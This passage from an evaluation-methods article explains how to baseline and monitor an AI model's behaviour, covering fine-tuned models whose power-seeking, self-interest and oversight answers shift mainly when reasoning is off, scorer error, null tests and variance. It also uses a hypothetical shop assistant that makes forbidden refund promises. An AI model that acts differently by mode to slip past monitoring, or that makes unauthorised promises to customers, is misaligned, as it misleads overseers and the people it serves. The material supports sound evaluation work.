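| 100% | -12.1 | -42.9 | -30.6 | 7% | 54% |

In the 75% row, the size of the shift for the same weights depended on whether reasoning was on. With reasoning on, the shift was 1.2 points, with an interval from -3.2 to +1.4, so Kaplan could not detect any change. With reasoning off, it was 30.4 points, with an interval from 21 to 40. A team that measured only with reasoning on would have correctly concluded that the model had barely changed in that mode, but would have missed the large shift in a product that skips reasoning to save time.

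Kaplan also used a published method to measure how far the model's internal activity had moved in a direction associated with a trait. For power-seeking, the 75% version had moved 71% as far as the fully harmful one, which is consistent with the answers given without reasoning. These internal measurements are harder to interpret than the answers, because training on correct advice alone moved the same measurement about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it, without making the model's behaviour worse.

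In a separate experiment, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after a set number of tokens and had the model answer from there. For the 75% version, 256 tokens of reasoning, only a few sentences, hid most of the change, reducing the shift from 20.9 points to 4.7. In most of those runs, the model had not finished reasoning when he stopped it. For the fully harmful version, 256 tokens reduced the shift from 39.8 points to 20.4, and longer reasoning never brought it below about 15.

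The 20.9 points came from the same weights as the 30.4 in the table, and the model did not reason in either case. A third experiment gave 22.9. The hidden change is real, but the spread in these figures leaves its size uncertain.

Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly true. The training examples were plain questions and answers, so the training may mainly have changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. He did not test this directly by training on the same answers with reasoning included. To check whether the content of the reasoning matters or only its presence, he replaced it with 256 tokens of repeated dots or one repeated sentence. The shift for the 75% version fell from about 23 points to 15 with filler, compared with 5 with real reasoning. This is consistent with any text in the reasoning slot moving the model back towards its earlier behaviour, but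 the filler had a clear effect in only one of four comparisons.

It is also possible that reasoning restores the effect of the developer's original safety training. This would explain why real reasoning hid more than dots did. It also fits the content of the reasoning, which was about as acceptable as the answers. Unacceptable reasoning led to an acceptable answer in only 6 of 349 replies from the 75% version, so the model was not generally reasoning one way and answering another.

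The remaining explanation is a ceiling effect. Reasoning raised the acceptable rate of every version, including the one trained on correct advice, which went from 84% to 97%. Versions that all score close to 100% can't differ by much. But a ceiling effect can't account for 30 points, so it is at most a partial explanation.

These results come from two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Kaplan made the changes on purpose and didn't test updates by a provider. Most of the versions come from a single training run, and he ran the tests with reasoning on using different servers from the one that ran the comparison version, which adds some noise. He cites a 2025 study by Chua and colleagues in which a larger Qwen model, trained only on harmful medical advice, still gave bad answers with reasoning on. That agrees with the last row of the table, but it doesn't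 show whether reasoning would hide a smaller dose in a larger model.

Even if the effect is smaller elsewhere, a baseline taken with reasoning on can't replace one taken with it off. The invented shop's 8% applies to its assistant with reasoning on. If the shop might switch reasoning off to answer customers faster, it should measure that setting now, while the original model is still available. The second baseline is useful even if the shop never switches, because a harmful change may appear first with reasoning off.

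### Categories, grades and the ceiling

A scorer can sort answers into categories or grade them on a scale. Grading can in principle detect a partial change, such as an answer that is still acceptable but more self-serving than before. Kaplan tried both methods on the same stored answers, using one model to sort them into his categories and another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to grade them from 1 to 7 with written criteria.

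The seven-step grades added little to the categories. They showed every difference between harmful and correct training that the categories had shown on self-interest, and they also missed the hidden change in the 75% version. The version trained on correct advice had received the top grade on 97% of its answers, and finer grades don't help when nearly every answer is already at the top. Harder scenarios would help, and so would a setting in which the model does less well, as Qwen did without reasoning.

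In one case the two methods gave opposite results. With reasoning off, training on correct advice appeared to raise Qwen's acceptable rate on self-interest by 5.0 points, while its average grade fell by 0.14. The 5-point gain depended on answers that took no position, for which Kaplan had no category. When he set these aside, the gain shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Setting such answers aside also reduced a difference between two servers from 2.8 points to 0.3.

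Such answers are hard to score, and Kaplan's human and AI reviewers disagreed about them. Leaving them out changes which questions the comparison covers, and forcing them into a category adds errors. The invented shop will have the same problem when its assistant replies to a refund request by asking for the order number. That reply contains no promise, so the scorer leaves it unmarked, but a later version that asks more questions before deciding would then appear to make fewer false promises. If the shop put these replies in a separate category, it could calculate its false-promise rate with and without them and see whether the conclusion changes.

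### Checking the scorer against known answers

People usually check a scorer by labelling a sample of answers without seeing the scorer's labels. Kaplan's check used 60 replies from all three sets of questions. An AI system labelled all 60, and Kaplan himself labelled only 20. The scorer agreed with these reviewers 96% of the time, counting only replies that took a clear position. A scorer that is wrong about one answer in ten would still get 20 out of 20 right about 12% of the time, so 20 human labels can't rule out an error rate high enough to matter.

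The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) avoided human labelling by constructing 210 short answers to science questions. Each answer contained some facts from a ten-item checklist and lacked others, so the right verdict on every item was known from the start. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked the answers against the list. It got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong, nearly always by accepting a fact that was missing. It accepted 10.4% of the missing facts and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might remove a large share of them.

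Some evaluators skip the labels and report a reliability coefficient, which they can calculate from the scorer's verdicts alone. Zhu calculated a common one, KR-20, and got 0.522 for the scorer's verdicts and 0.523 for the perfect verdicts. The coefficient mostly reflects how much the answers differ from one another, so it can't show whether the scorer is accurate.

The scoring also needs a rule for unreadable output. The scorer did not give ten clear verdicts for 30 of the 210 answers, and 28 of those 30 were answers to the same two questions. Zhu also turned the verdicts into a pass or fail, with a pass mark of five facts. The scorer's pass-or-fail decision was right for 92.8% of the answers with readable output, but for only 79.5% of all 210 if unreadable output counts as an error.

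The invented shop can write answers that definitely contain a forbidden promise, in several styles, and count how many the scorer catches. It can also have staff read the real answers. Reading the 40 that the scorer marked will reveal its false alarms. Any missed promises are among the other 460, and a random sample of 100 of them may not find any. If the scorer had missed a dozen, which is a lot next to a count of 40, the sample would contain none of them about 5% of the time. Since there are only 500 short answers, the shop would do better to have somebody read them all once.

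### When scoring errors cancel

A baseline doesn't need a perfect scorer. Kaplan argues that a scorer can even be less capable than the model it scores, as long as it makes the same errors before and after a change, because those errors then cancel in the comparison. This is mostly right, but even in the best case the errors don't cancel completely.

Let $p$ be the true behaviour rate. Suppose the scorer marks a share $s$ of the answers that really show the behaviour and, by mistake, a share $f$ of those that don't. The recorded rate is then

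$$q = sp + f(1-p).$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same at both measurements, the recorded change is

$$q_2 - q_1 = (s-f)(p_2-p_1).$$

An unchanged model gives a difference of zero on average, however poor the scorer is. A real change shows up in the right direction as long as $s$ is larger than $f$, but it looks smaller than it is. When Kaplan tested his scorer for medical advice on published answers of known quality, it caught 77% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the correct ones. If the scorer did equally well on Qwen's own answers, recorded changes would be 77% of their true size, and the 54% of harmful medical answers in the table would mean a true rate of about 70%.

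The scorer's errors do not cancel when the assistant's behaviour changes in a way the scorer does not detect. The invented shop's scorer looks for promised refunds. If the assistant began to offer forbidden store credit instead, the recorded rate could fall while the shop lost just as much money. If the shop keeps every answer, it might find this later by rescoring them with a better instruction.

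Scoring errors also fail to cancel when $s$ or $f$ changes between versions of the model. Suppose the shop's scorer catches 90% of forbidden promises and wrongly marks 1% of other answers, so that the recorded 8% corresponds to a true rate of 7.9%. An update then makes the assistant's language vaguer, so the scorer catches only 60% of the promises. The recorded rate drops to 5.6% although the assistant makes as many promises as before. The new code formatting in the 2023 comparison of GPT-4 versions had a similar effect.

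Kaplan's null tests show that the scorer adds no false difference between two samples from one model. He takes this as direct evidence that scoring errors cancel. But both samples come from the same version, so $s$ and $f$ have no reason to differ between them, and a null test can't reveal errors that depend on the version. To find those, the shop would also have to label a sample of answers from the updated assistant and compare the scorer's error rates on the two versions.

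### How much depends on the choice of scorer

Different scoring models can give very different rates for the same answers. Messing took 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and collected responses from four models, which left 141 prompt-and-response pairs after three refusals. Three scoring models judged whether each response was safe, with repeated calls and varied instruction wordings and temperatures. Messing then estimated how much each of these choices contributed to the uncertainty in the overall safety rate.

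The choice of scorer contributed 43.8%. Another 16.7% came from scorers disagreeing about particular responses, beyond differences in their general strictness, and 12.4% from scorers reacting differently to the wording of the instruction. The wording itself contributed less than 0.5%. The scorers agreed about most responses, 94% of which counted as safe, and disagreed mainly about a few borderline cases.

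The usual margin of error reflects only the sample of responses, not the choice of scorer or the wording of the instruction. In Messing's safety example and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Using three scorers and three wordings of the instruction cut the standard error of the safety rate by about half, at nine times the cost.

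This uncertainty is about the level of a rate, so it matters when the shop compares its 8% with the 1% it will tolerate. Much of it should disappear when the shop compares two versions with one fixed scorer, because a strict scorer will be strict both times. A scorer that is stricter with one system than with another would still affect the comparison, and Messing's analysis does not include a term for that error.

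That kind of error can be large. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench and then grade all the answers from 1 to 10. If the graders differed only in strictness, each would find the same gap between any two models. But Gemini 3 Flash beat the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B by 2.7 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, by 0.6 when Llama 3.3 70B graded them, and tied with it when Qwen itself was the grader.

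More specific criteria helped only partly. On a second test, which simulates mental health support and has detailed grading criteria, four of the five scorers ranked the models in the same order. Yet the gap between Claude and Qwen still ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 points on a 5-point scale, depending on the scorer. Some of this variation occurs because scorers favour their own answers, which Zhu and colleagues observed in both tests. Some occurs because certain scorers use less of the scale, which shrinks every gap in the same way that a low $s-f$ does.

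Anand measured this component on a larger scale and worked out what it means for the size of a test. The study covered the 42 combinations of model and prompt, here called systems, with nine scorers, three repeats and four sets of questions, about 350,000 judgments in all. Each scorer graded each answer from 0 to 5. When two systems answer the same questions and the same scorers grade them, the difficulty of the questions and the general strictness of the scorers drop out of the difference. The error that remains in each system's score has the variance

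$$V = \frac{V_{\text{question}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{scorer}}}{k} + \frac{V_{\text{both}}}{nk} + \frac{V_{\text{random}}}{nkr},$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $k$ the number of scorers and $r$ the number of repeats. The term $V_{\text{question}}$ describes systems that do better on some questions than on others, and $V_{\text{scorer}}$ describes scorers that favour some systems over others. The last two terms cover combinations of system, question and scorer, and random variation.

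Every term except $V_{\text{scorer}}/k$ is divided by the number of questions. With one scorer, adding questions therefore shrinks the variance towards $V_{\text{scorer}}$ but never below it. With 30 questions and one scorer, two systems had to differ by 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the question set, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With unlimited questions, they would still have to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points.

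Anand also calculated how reliably one scorer could tell the systems apart, measured as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between systems. A common target is 0.8. On MT-Bench, a single scorer could not exceed 0.60 however many questions were used, and reaching the target with 30 questions would have taken 25 scorers. But the nine scorers included an outdated model and one that Anand had chosen because it was weak. With only the six current models, the single-scorer limit rose to 0.798, and five scorers were enough to reach the target with 30 questions. On the other three question sets, a single current scorer could exceed 0.8.

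These figures don't apply directly to a baseline. The systems were different models with different prompts, and two versions of one model probably write more alike, which would give a scorer less reason to favour one over the other. The scorers also graded general quality, while the shop's scorer answers a narrow question about refunds. Both differences suggest that the shop's problem is smaller, but nobody has measured this term for an ordinary update to a single model. The algebra is the same whatever the size of the term, so adding scenarios won't correct for a scorer that treats the new version differently.

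A second scorer gives some protection, since it halves the $V_{\text{scorer}}/k$ term. It should be a different model, preferably from another developer. When Anand used the same model through two providers, the two disagreed only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as different models did, so they were almost one scorer. Zhu and colleagues suggest rotating several scorers so that each marks an equal share of the answers. This costs no more than using one and cancels the differences in their average strictness, but it leaves any bias they all share. The shop could have each of five scorers mark two of the ten runs of each scenario, but it would have to keep the same arrangement for later measurements.

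A team that has kept its old answers can also show a scorer the old and new answers side by side and ask which is better. Anand compared each of 12 systems with one fixed model this way on 24 questions, and the scorers hardly differed in which systems they favoured. The limit on reliability rose to 0.986. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the team needs to show each pair in both orders. The method gives no rate to compare with the shop's 1% limit, so it can only supplement the main scorer. If the recorded rate falls after an update but the scorer prefers the old answers side by side, the shop should have people read both sets before it believes either result.

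## Measuring how much an unchanged system varies

Even with the configuration and the scorer fixed, the invented shop is unlikely to get exactly 8% again. Its assistant may promise a refund in one run of a borderline scenario and decline in the next. The shop needs to know how much its results vary between runs before it can treat a later difference as a change in the assistant's behaviour.

### The null test, step by step

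A null test measures these differences by comparing a system with itself. Kaplan adapted it from an earlier paper of his own, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which tested whether techniques for running a model faster make its text worse. The test has four steps:

1. Run every scenario in two separate sets of runs, change nothing between them, and score both sets in the same way.
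2. For each scenario, subtract the rate in one set from the rate in the other, then average these differences.
3. Calculate a 95% interval for the average. Kaplan draws scenarios at random, with repeats allowed, until he has as many as he started with, and recalculates the average difference. He does this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results gives the interval.
4. Check whether the interval contains zero. The true difference is zero, so over many null tests about 1 interval in 20 should miss it. If more do, the intervals are too narrow and later comparisons will raise too many false alarms.

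Kaplan compared two samples from each of 40 configurations. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, but the differences went in both directions and averaged only 0.6 points. The interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is what chance would produce. It excluded zero in 1 case for oversight and in none for harmful requests.

These results are reassuring, but 40 comparisons are a fairly weak check. If the intervals really missed zero 10% of the time, Kaplan would have had about a 22% chance of seeing two or fewer misses.

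The shop can do a null test without any extra runs by dividing its ten runs of each scenario into two sets of five. Suppose 22 of the 40 forbidden promises fall in one set and 18 in the other. The rates are then 8.8% and 7.2%, a difference of 1.6 points, with an interval from about -2.8 to +6.0. The interval includes zero, so nothing looks wrong, and the shop has learned that two readings of 250 answers each can easily differ by a few points.

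### Variation between scenarios and between runs

A null test shows how much the readings vary. To see where the variation comes from, the shop can split it into two parts. Count each run as 1 if the scorer finds the behaviour and 0 if not. Let $p_i$ be the behaviour rate in scenario $i$, and $p$ the average rate over all $N$ scenarios. The variance of one run of a randomly chosen scenario is $p(1-p)$, and

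$$p(1-p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-p)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i).$$

The term with $(p_i-p)^2$ is the *between-scenario variance*, which is large when the model behaves badly in some scenarios and well in others. The term with $p_i(1-p_i)$ is the *run-to-run variance*, which is large when the model often gives different answers to the same scenario. The split is exact because the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ equals $p$ minus the average of $p_i^2$, and the average of $p_i^2$ equals $p^2$ plus the between-scenario variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance.

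The *intraclass correlation* is the between-scenario variance divided by the total. Take three toy scenarios in which a model shows some behaviour 0%, 30% and 60% of the time. The average rate is 30%, so the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The scenario rates differ from the average by 0.3, 0 and 0.3, and the average of the squares is 0.06. The run-to-run variance is the average of 0, 0.21 and 0.24, which is 0.15. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.06 / 0.21, or 0.29. Two other sets of scenarios with the same average give very different results:

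| Rates in the three scenarios | Between-scenario variance | Run-to-run variance | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0%, 30%, 60% | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0%, 0%, 90% | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.86 |

All three sets have a rate of 30%, but if a team reruns the same scenarios, the measured rate will vary much more for the set in the top row than for the one in the bottom row. Most of the variance in the bottom set comes from differences between scenarios, which stay the same from one run to the next.

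The invented shop has only the rates it observed in ten runs per scenario, which vary more than the true rates do. Even if every scenario had a true rate of 8%, about 22 of the 50 would produce ten clean runs by chance. Putting the observed rates directly into the formula gives a between-scenario variance of 0.017, a run-to-run variance of 0.057 and an intraclass correlation of 0.23. To correct for chance, the shop multiplies the run-to-run variance by 10/9, which gives 0.063, and subtracts a tenth of that from the between-scenario variance, which leaves 0.011. The intraclass correlation falls to about 0.15, so roughly 85% of the variance comes from the assistant answering the same scenario differently from run to run.

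This split explains the two margins in the shop's baseline. The margin of about 2 points includes only run-to-run variance, while the margin of nearly 4 points also includes between-scenario variance.

Some evaluators estimate run-to-run noise by running the whole set a few times and measuring the spread of the overall scores. Wang shows that this wastes most of the information. In his example, a model answers 100 questions five times each and is right half the time. A noise estimate based on the five overall scores has about 500 times the variance of one based on the separate questions, so its typical error is about 22 times as large. The calculation assumes that runs of different questions are independent, an assumption that could fail if something on the server affects a whole day's runs.

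The formula also shows why a team can't use another model's null-test result. In Kaplan's study, Qwen with reasoning on gave the acceptable answer on self-interest about 95% of the time, so $p(1-p)$ was about 0.05. Llama did so about 63% of the time, so its $p(1-p)$ was about 0.23, nearly five times as large.

### How much of the noise comes from the scorer

The difference between two samples also includes the scorer's inconsistency. To measure this, Kaplan had the scorer label the same 600 replies again, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. He then divided the noise in his comparisons of fine-tuned versions into three parts. The scorer's inconsistency accounted for 2% to 16%, and the models' randomness for 73% to 96%. The remaining 0% to 25% arose because fine-tuning changed the answers to some questions more than others. The scorer's share reached 16% only in the comparison where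 the models varied least, and the total noise there was small.

These figures are consistent with Messing's study, in which the choice of scorer was the largest source of uncertainty, at 43.8%, because rescoring with one model and switching to another measure different things. A scorer that is far too strict can still give every reply the same label twice, so rescoring would find almost no noise. The strictness shows up only when a different scorer labels the replies. Constant strictness largely cancels when two readings are compared, so the shop can expect little noise from its scorer from month to month, as long as it keeps the same one.

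One scorer's inconsistency can still matter when the task is longer. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) tests agents that work with images and tools. When the researchers ran the agents from the start three times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When they kept the recorded runs and repeated only the scoring, it was 0.95 and 0.79, which suggests that the scorer was about as noisy as the agents. But a standard deviation from three values is very imprecise, and the true one could plausibly be half as large or six times as large. Kimi's results illustrate this, since they varied less across new runs than across repeated scoring, even though new runs also need scoring and should vary at least as much.

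### Agents vary in their paths as well as their results

An agent takes several steps, and a different choice early on can affect everything after it. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Mehta had four models each answer 200 questions ten times. The questions came from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. On average, ten runs of the same question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. For Llama, the runs first diverged at the second step on about half of the questions.

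When the ten runs took at most two different paths, the answers were right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when they took four or more. The gap remained after Mehta controlled for question difficulty. Mehta also estimated that ranking the models by a single run would put them in the wrong order 29.3% of the time.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, studied agents that call tools to search email, look up contacts or schedule meetings. Six models did 19 tasks ten times each. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models. To measure how similar two runs were, Yagubyan counted how many tool calls would have to be added, removed or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. The similarity score was 1 minus this number divided by the length of the longer sequence. If the shop's assistant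 looked up the order once in one run and twice in another, the similarity would be 0.5.

The tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.87. The details that the models passed to the tools, such as search words and dates, agreed less well, at 0.69, and the final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time. Where the tool sequences were most alike, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where they were least alike, but differences in the details passed to the tools had no clear relation to success. Part of the gap in correctness comes from the scoring, because Yagubyan counted a run as wrong if it left out a required tool, and leaving out a tool also makes the sequences less alike.

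The shop should therefore record its assistant's actions as well as its replies, for example by tracking the share of runs in which the assistant looks up the order before answering. That share might fall after an update even if the rate of forbidden promises stays at 8%.

The same agent can also vary a great deal in how well it does a task from one run to the next. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. In each task, the agent could use a specialist model, but had to find it and learn to operate it. The researchers tried 432 configurations per task, varying the information, time limit, model size and other settings. About 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. This is a large share given how much the configurations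 differed. The largest model, for example, had about eleven times as many parameters as the smallest. The figure covers only genuine attempts, so it leaves out variation in whether the agent produces an answer at all.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, used the intraclass correlation to describe agents that search the web. They usually ran each question 64 times, enough for chance to have little effect on the observed rates. On GAIA, a set of questions that need tools and several steps of reasoning, the correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. The lowest value was for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where about 70% of the variance came from differences between runs of the same question. Some of the variation may have come from outside the model, because they counted runs longer than 120 seconds as wrong, and a slow server would add to those failures.

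The correlation can fall even when a system behaves better and varies less from run to run. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore go too far in treating a low correlation as a sign of an unreliable agent, and in arguing that people should trust a gain in accuracy only if the correlation also rises. Suppose a repair changed the rates of unwanted behaviour in the toy scenarios from 0%, 30% and 60% to 10% in each. The overall rate would fall from 30% to 10% and the run-to-run variance from 0.15 to 0.09, but the correlation would drop from 0.29 to zero because the scenarios no longer differ.

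The correlation can also be high when results vary a lot between runs. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.629, about twice that of GPT-4o. But GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time and GPT-4o only 6.6%, so GPT-5's total variance was much larger. Its run-to-run variance works out at about 0.09, compared with 0.04 for GPT-4o. A team that reruns the same questions would therefore see more noise from GPT-5, so a baseline should record both variances as well as their ratio.

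### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, it can give different answers to the same prompt. The probabilities can change slightly from one request to the next because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the order of the steps affects the rounding. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

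A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and because of rounding, the order of addition can slightly change the result. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software on a graphics processor chooses this order for speed, and that the fastest order depends on how many requests the server is handling together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) stresses that rounding alone doesn't fully explain the variation, since the same group of requests can give the same result every time. Users see variation because their requests are grouped with different requests from other customers each time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

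*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that answers can also vary with the type and number of graphics processors, even when the weights, prompts and software are identical.

Nicholson's figures roughly fit this account. At temperature 0, the number of distinct answers was about 9% of the number of runs for Llama 3.1 8B, which ran on its own machine and handled one request at a time, compared with 24% for GPT-4o-mini on its provider's servers. Each prompt was run 20 or 30 times, so a model that always repeated its answer would have scored 3% to 5%, and the local model came fairly close to that. But the two models differ in more than their servers, and batching doesn't explain the variation that remained in the local model.

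Small differences in wording can also change what an agent does. In a February 2026 preprint of the same study, Mehta repeated 20 questions with Llama 3.1 70B at temperature 0 and still found an average of 2.2 different action sequences, which the preprint compares with 4.2 at temperature 0.7. But 4.2 is also the average for all 100 questions, so the two averages may not cover the same questions and the size of the reduction is uncertain. Kaplan's scorer also ran at temperature 0 and changed its label on 1.5% of replies.

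Engineers can remove this kind of variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact repetition as a solvable engineering problem, though the existing solutions slow the server down. A team that hosts its own model could accept the slower speed, but the invented shop depends on its provider to make that change.

Setting the temperature to 0 also helps a baseline less than one might expect. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that run-to-run noise was larger than the noise from the choice of questions at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. At a low temperature, a question that a model gets right 70% of the time tends to become one it gets right nearly always or almost never, which moves variance from within questions to between them. The shop's customers also use the model at 0.7, so the shop should measure at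 that temperature and accept the noise.

### Spreading the runs over days and servers

All the estimates so far could be too small if the team collects its runs in one afternoon. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for nearly three months. They found no lasting trend in the scores, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages. The combined pattern spanned about 14% of the scale from its highest to its lowest point.

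That span overstates the usual effect, because the pattern combines six cycles that rarely all peak together. Each cycle moved the score by only about 1.5% of the scale in either direction. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may switch to cheaper ways of running a model when demand is high, but they could not check this without access to the servers. They also used only one problem. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports a shorter check with GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend. Replies came faster at the weekend, but the average results were fairly stable.

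A team that runs its test only once a day can't tell a real drop in performance from ordinary noise. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tasks on current models once a day from 17 to 31 August 2026. The three best models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, often swapped ranks. The swaps could reflect changes on the providers' side, but with one run a day, unchanged models of similar ability would also swap ranks by chance.

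The evidence that servers differ is weaker than Kaplan's figure of up to 3 points suggests. The drop of 2.8 points from one of his servers to a later one had an interval from -5.6 to -0.3, which only just excludes zero, and the drop nearly vanished without the replies that took no position. He also switched graphics card models after his first experiment, so the hardware may have contributed. Still, a real difference of this size would be larger than many changes a team hopes to detect, and spreading the runs across servers takes almost no extra effort.

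The invented shop could do two of its ten runs of each scenario on each of five days, at different hours and including a weekend. For the null test, it would put one of each day's two runs of a scenario in each set, so that both sets cover the same days and any difference between them is run-to-run noise. It can then compare the five daily rates, each of which comes from 100 runs. With a run-to-run variance of 0.063, the daily rates would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points by chance alone. If they vary much more than that, something is affecting whole days at a time, and the shop should add more days before it fixes the baseline, because more runs on the same days would not average the effect out. A team that hosts its own model can make the same check between servers by sending one of each day's two runs of a scenario to a second machine.

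## How many scenarios and how many runs

Once a team has estimated its between-scenario and run-to-run variance, it can work out how many scenarios and runs it needs before paying for them. The invented shop needs many different scenarios to estimate how often its assistant promises forbidden refunds across all disputes of some kind. If it only wants to know whether the rate has changed on the scenarios it already has, it can learn a lot by repeating them.

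Suppose the shop treats its first 50 scenarios as a trial and plans a wider baseline that also covers worn clothes, sale items and gifts without receipts. In this invented example, the assistant's rate across the wider range of disputes is 10%. The between-scenario variance, $B$, is 0.036 and the run-to-run variance, $W$, is 0.054. They add up to 0.09, which is 10% times 90%.

### The uncertainty of a rate

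Suppose the shop draws $I$ scenarios at random from all such disputes and runs each one $R$ times. In scenario $i$ it observes a rate of $p_i + e_i$, where $p_i$ is the true rate and $e_i$ is the luck of those $R$ runs. The true rates have variance $B$. The luck has variance $p_i(1-p_i)/R$, which averages $W/R$ over the scenarios. Averaging $I$ independent scenarios divides both by $I$, so the variance of the measured rate is

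$$\frac{B}{I} + \frac{W}{IR}.$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out this formula for language model tests. It shows that extra runs shrink only the part that contains $W$, while extra scenarios shrink both. If the shop can afford 400 answers, it could spend them in several ways:

| Scenarios × runs | $B/I$ | $W/(IR)$ | Standard error of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 10 | 0.00090 | 0.000135 | 3.2 points |
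| 100 × 4 | 0.00036 | 0.000135 | 2.2 points |
| 400 × 1 | 0.00009 | 0.000135 | 1.5 points |

The margin of error is about two standard errors, so the shop would know its rate to within about 6 points with 40 scenarios and about 3 points with 400. Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for agents. They calculate that when $B$ is five times $W$, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

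This comparison assumes that scenarios cost nothing to write, but somebody has to write and review each one. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, add that cost. If a scenario costs $c_s$ to produce and a run costs $c_r$, a budget of $C$ pays for $C/(c_s + Rc_r)$ scenarios. Putting that number into the variance formula and minimising gives the best number of runs per scenario:

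$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\cdot\frac{c_s}{c_r}}.$$

For the shop, $W/B$ is 1.5. It should run each scenario about four times if a scenario costs as much as 10 runs, and about twelve times if it costs as much as 100. The exact number of runs matters little. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, on their own test, using five runs when 16 would be best widens the interval by only 1.3%.

### What repetition can buy

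Running each scenario many times instead of once reduces the variance of a rate by at most a factor of $1 + W/B$, where $W$ is the variance between runs of the same scenario and $B$ is the variance between the scenarios' true rates. Zhou and colleagues measured this limit for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. The median was 1.34, so unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%.

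Repetition helped so little because the models were consistent. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, which left little random variation to average out. The researchers used a temperature of 0.3 and warn that a higher temperature or more problems of medium difficulty would raise the limit. The shop's invented figures give a limit of 2.5, so repetition could narrow its interval by up to 37%. A team has to measure the limit for the behaviour it plans to monitor.

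*Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method**, shows how the answer can also depend on what the team compares. The paper concerns audits of the brands that language models recommend, and it measures reliability as the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between questions. With $R$ runs this is

$$G = \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_r/R},$$

where $V_q$ is the variance between questions and $V_r$ the variance between runs of one question. Across 250 different questions, five runs gave a reliability of 0.96, and one or two runs were enough to reach 0.80. Across five versions of a single question about gifts, five runs gave only 0.27, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52.

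A model names very different numbers of brands in response to different questions, so even a noisy measurement can rank the questions. The number varies much less between versions of one question, and similar noise can hide the difference. The shop would likewise struggle to show that its assistant gives in more often to an angry customer than to a polite one, even if it could easily tell its hardest scenarios from its easiest.

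Reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes $4V_r/V_q$ runs. If reliability is 0.27 with five runs, that is about 54 runs. At the top of the interval for that estimate it is about 18, and at the bottom no number of runs is enough. Żatuchin therefore withdrew the fixed run counts recommended in the paper's first version, which were based on synthetic data, and now advises setting the number from a pilot. The contrast is more useful here than the exact figures, because Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method and the data are counts of brands, not behaviours.

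High reliability also doesn't mean that a baseline can detect a small change. Adding some very easy and very hard scenarios would raise $G$ without helping the shop notice that its assistant had got worse.

### The uncertainty of a change

Now suppose the shop runs the same $I$ scenarios $R_0$ times for the baseline and $R_1$ times later. In scenario $i$, the observed difference is

$$(p_{i1} - p_{i0}) + (e_{i1} - e_{i0}).$$

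The first bracket is the true change and the second is luck. Let $D$ be the variance of the true change from one scenario to another. The variance of the average difference is then

$$\frac{D}{I} + \frac{W}{IR_0} + \frac{W}{IR_1}.$$

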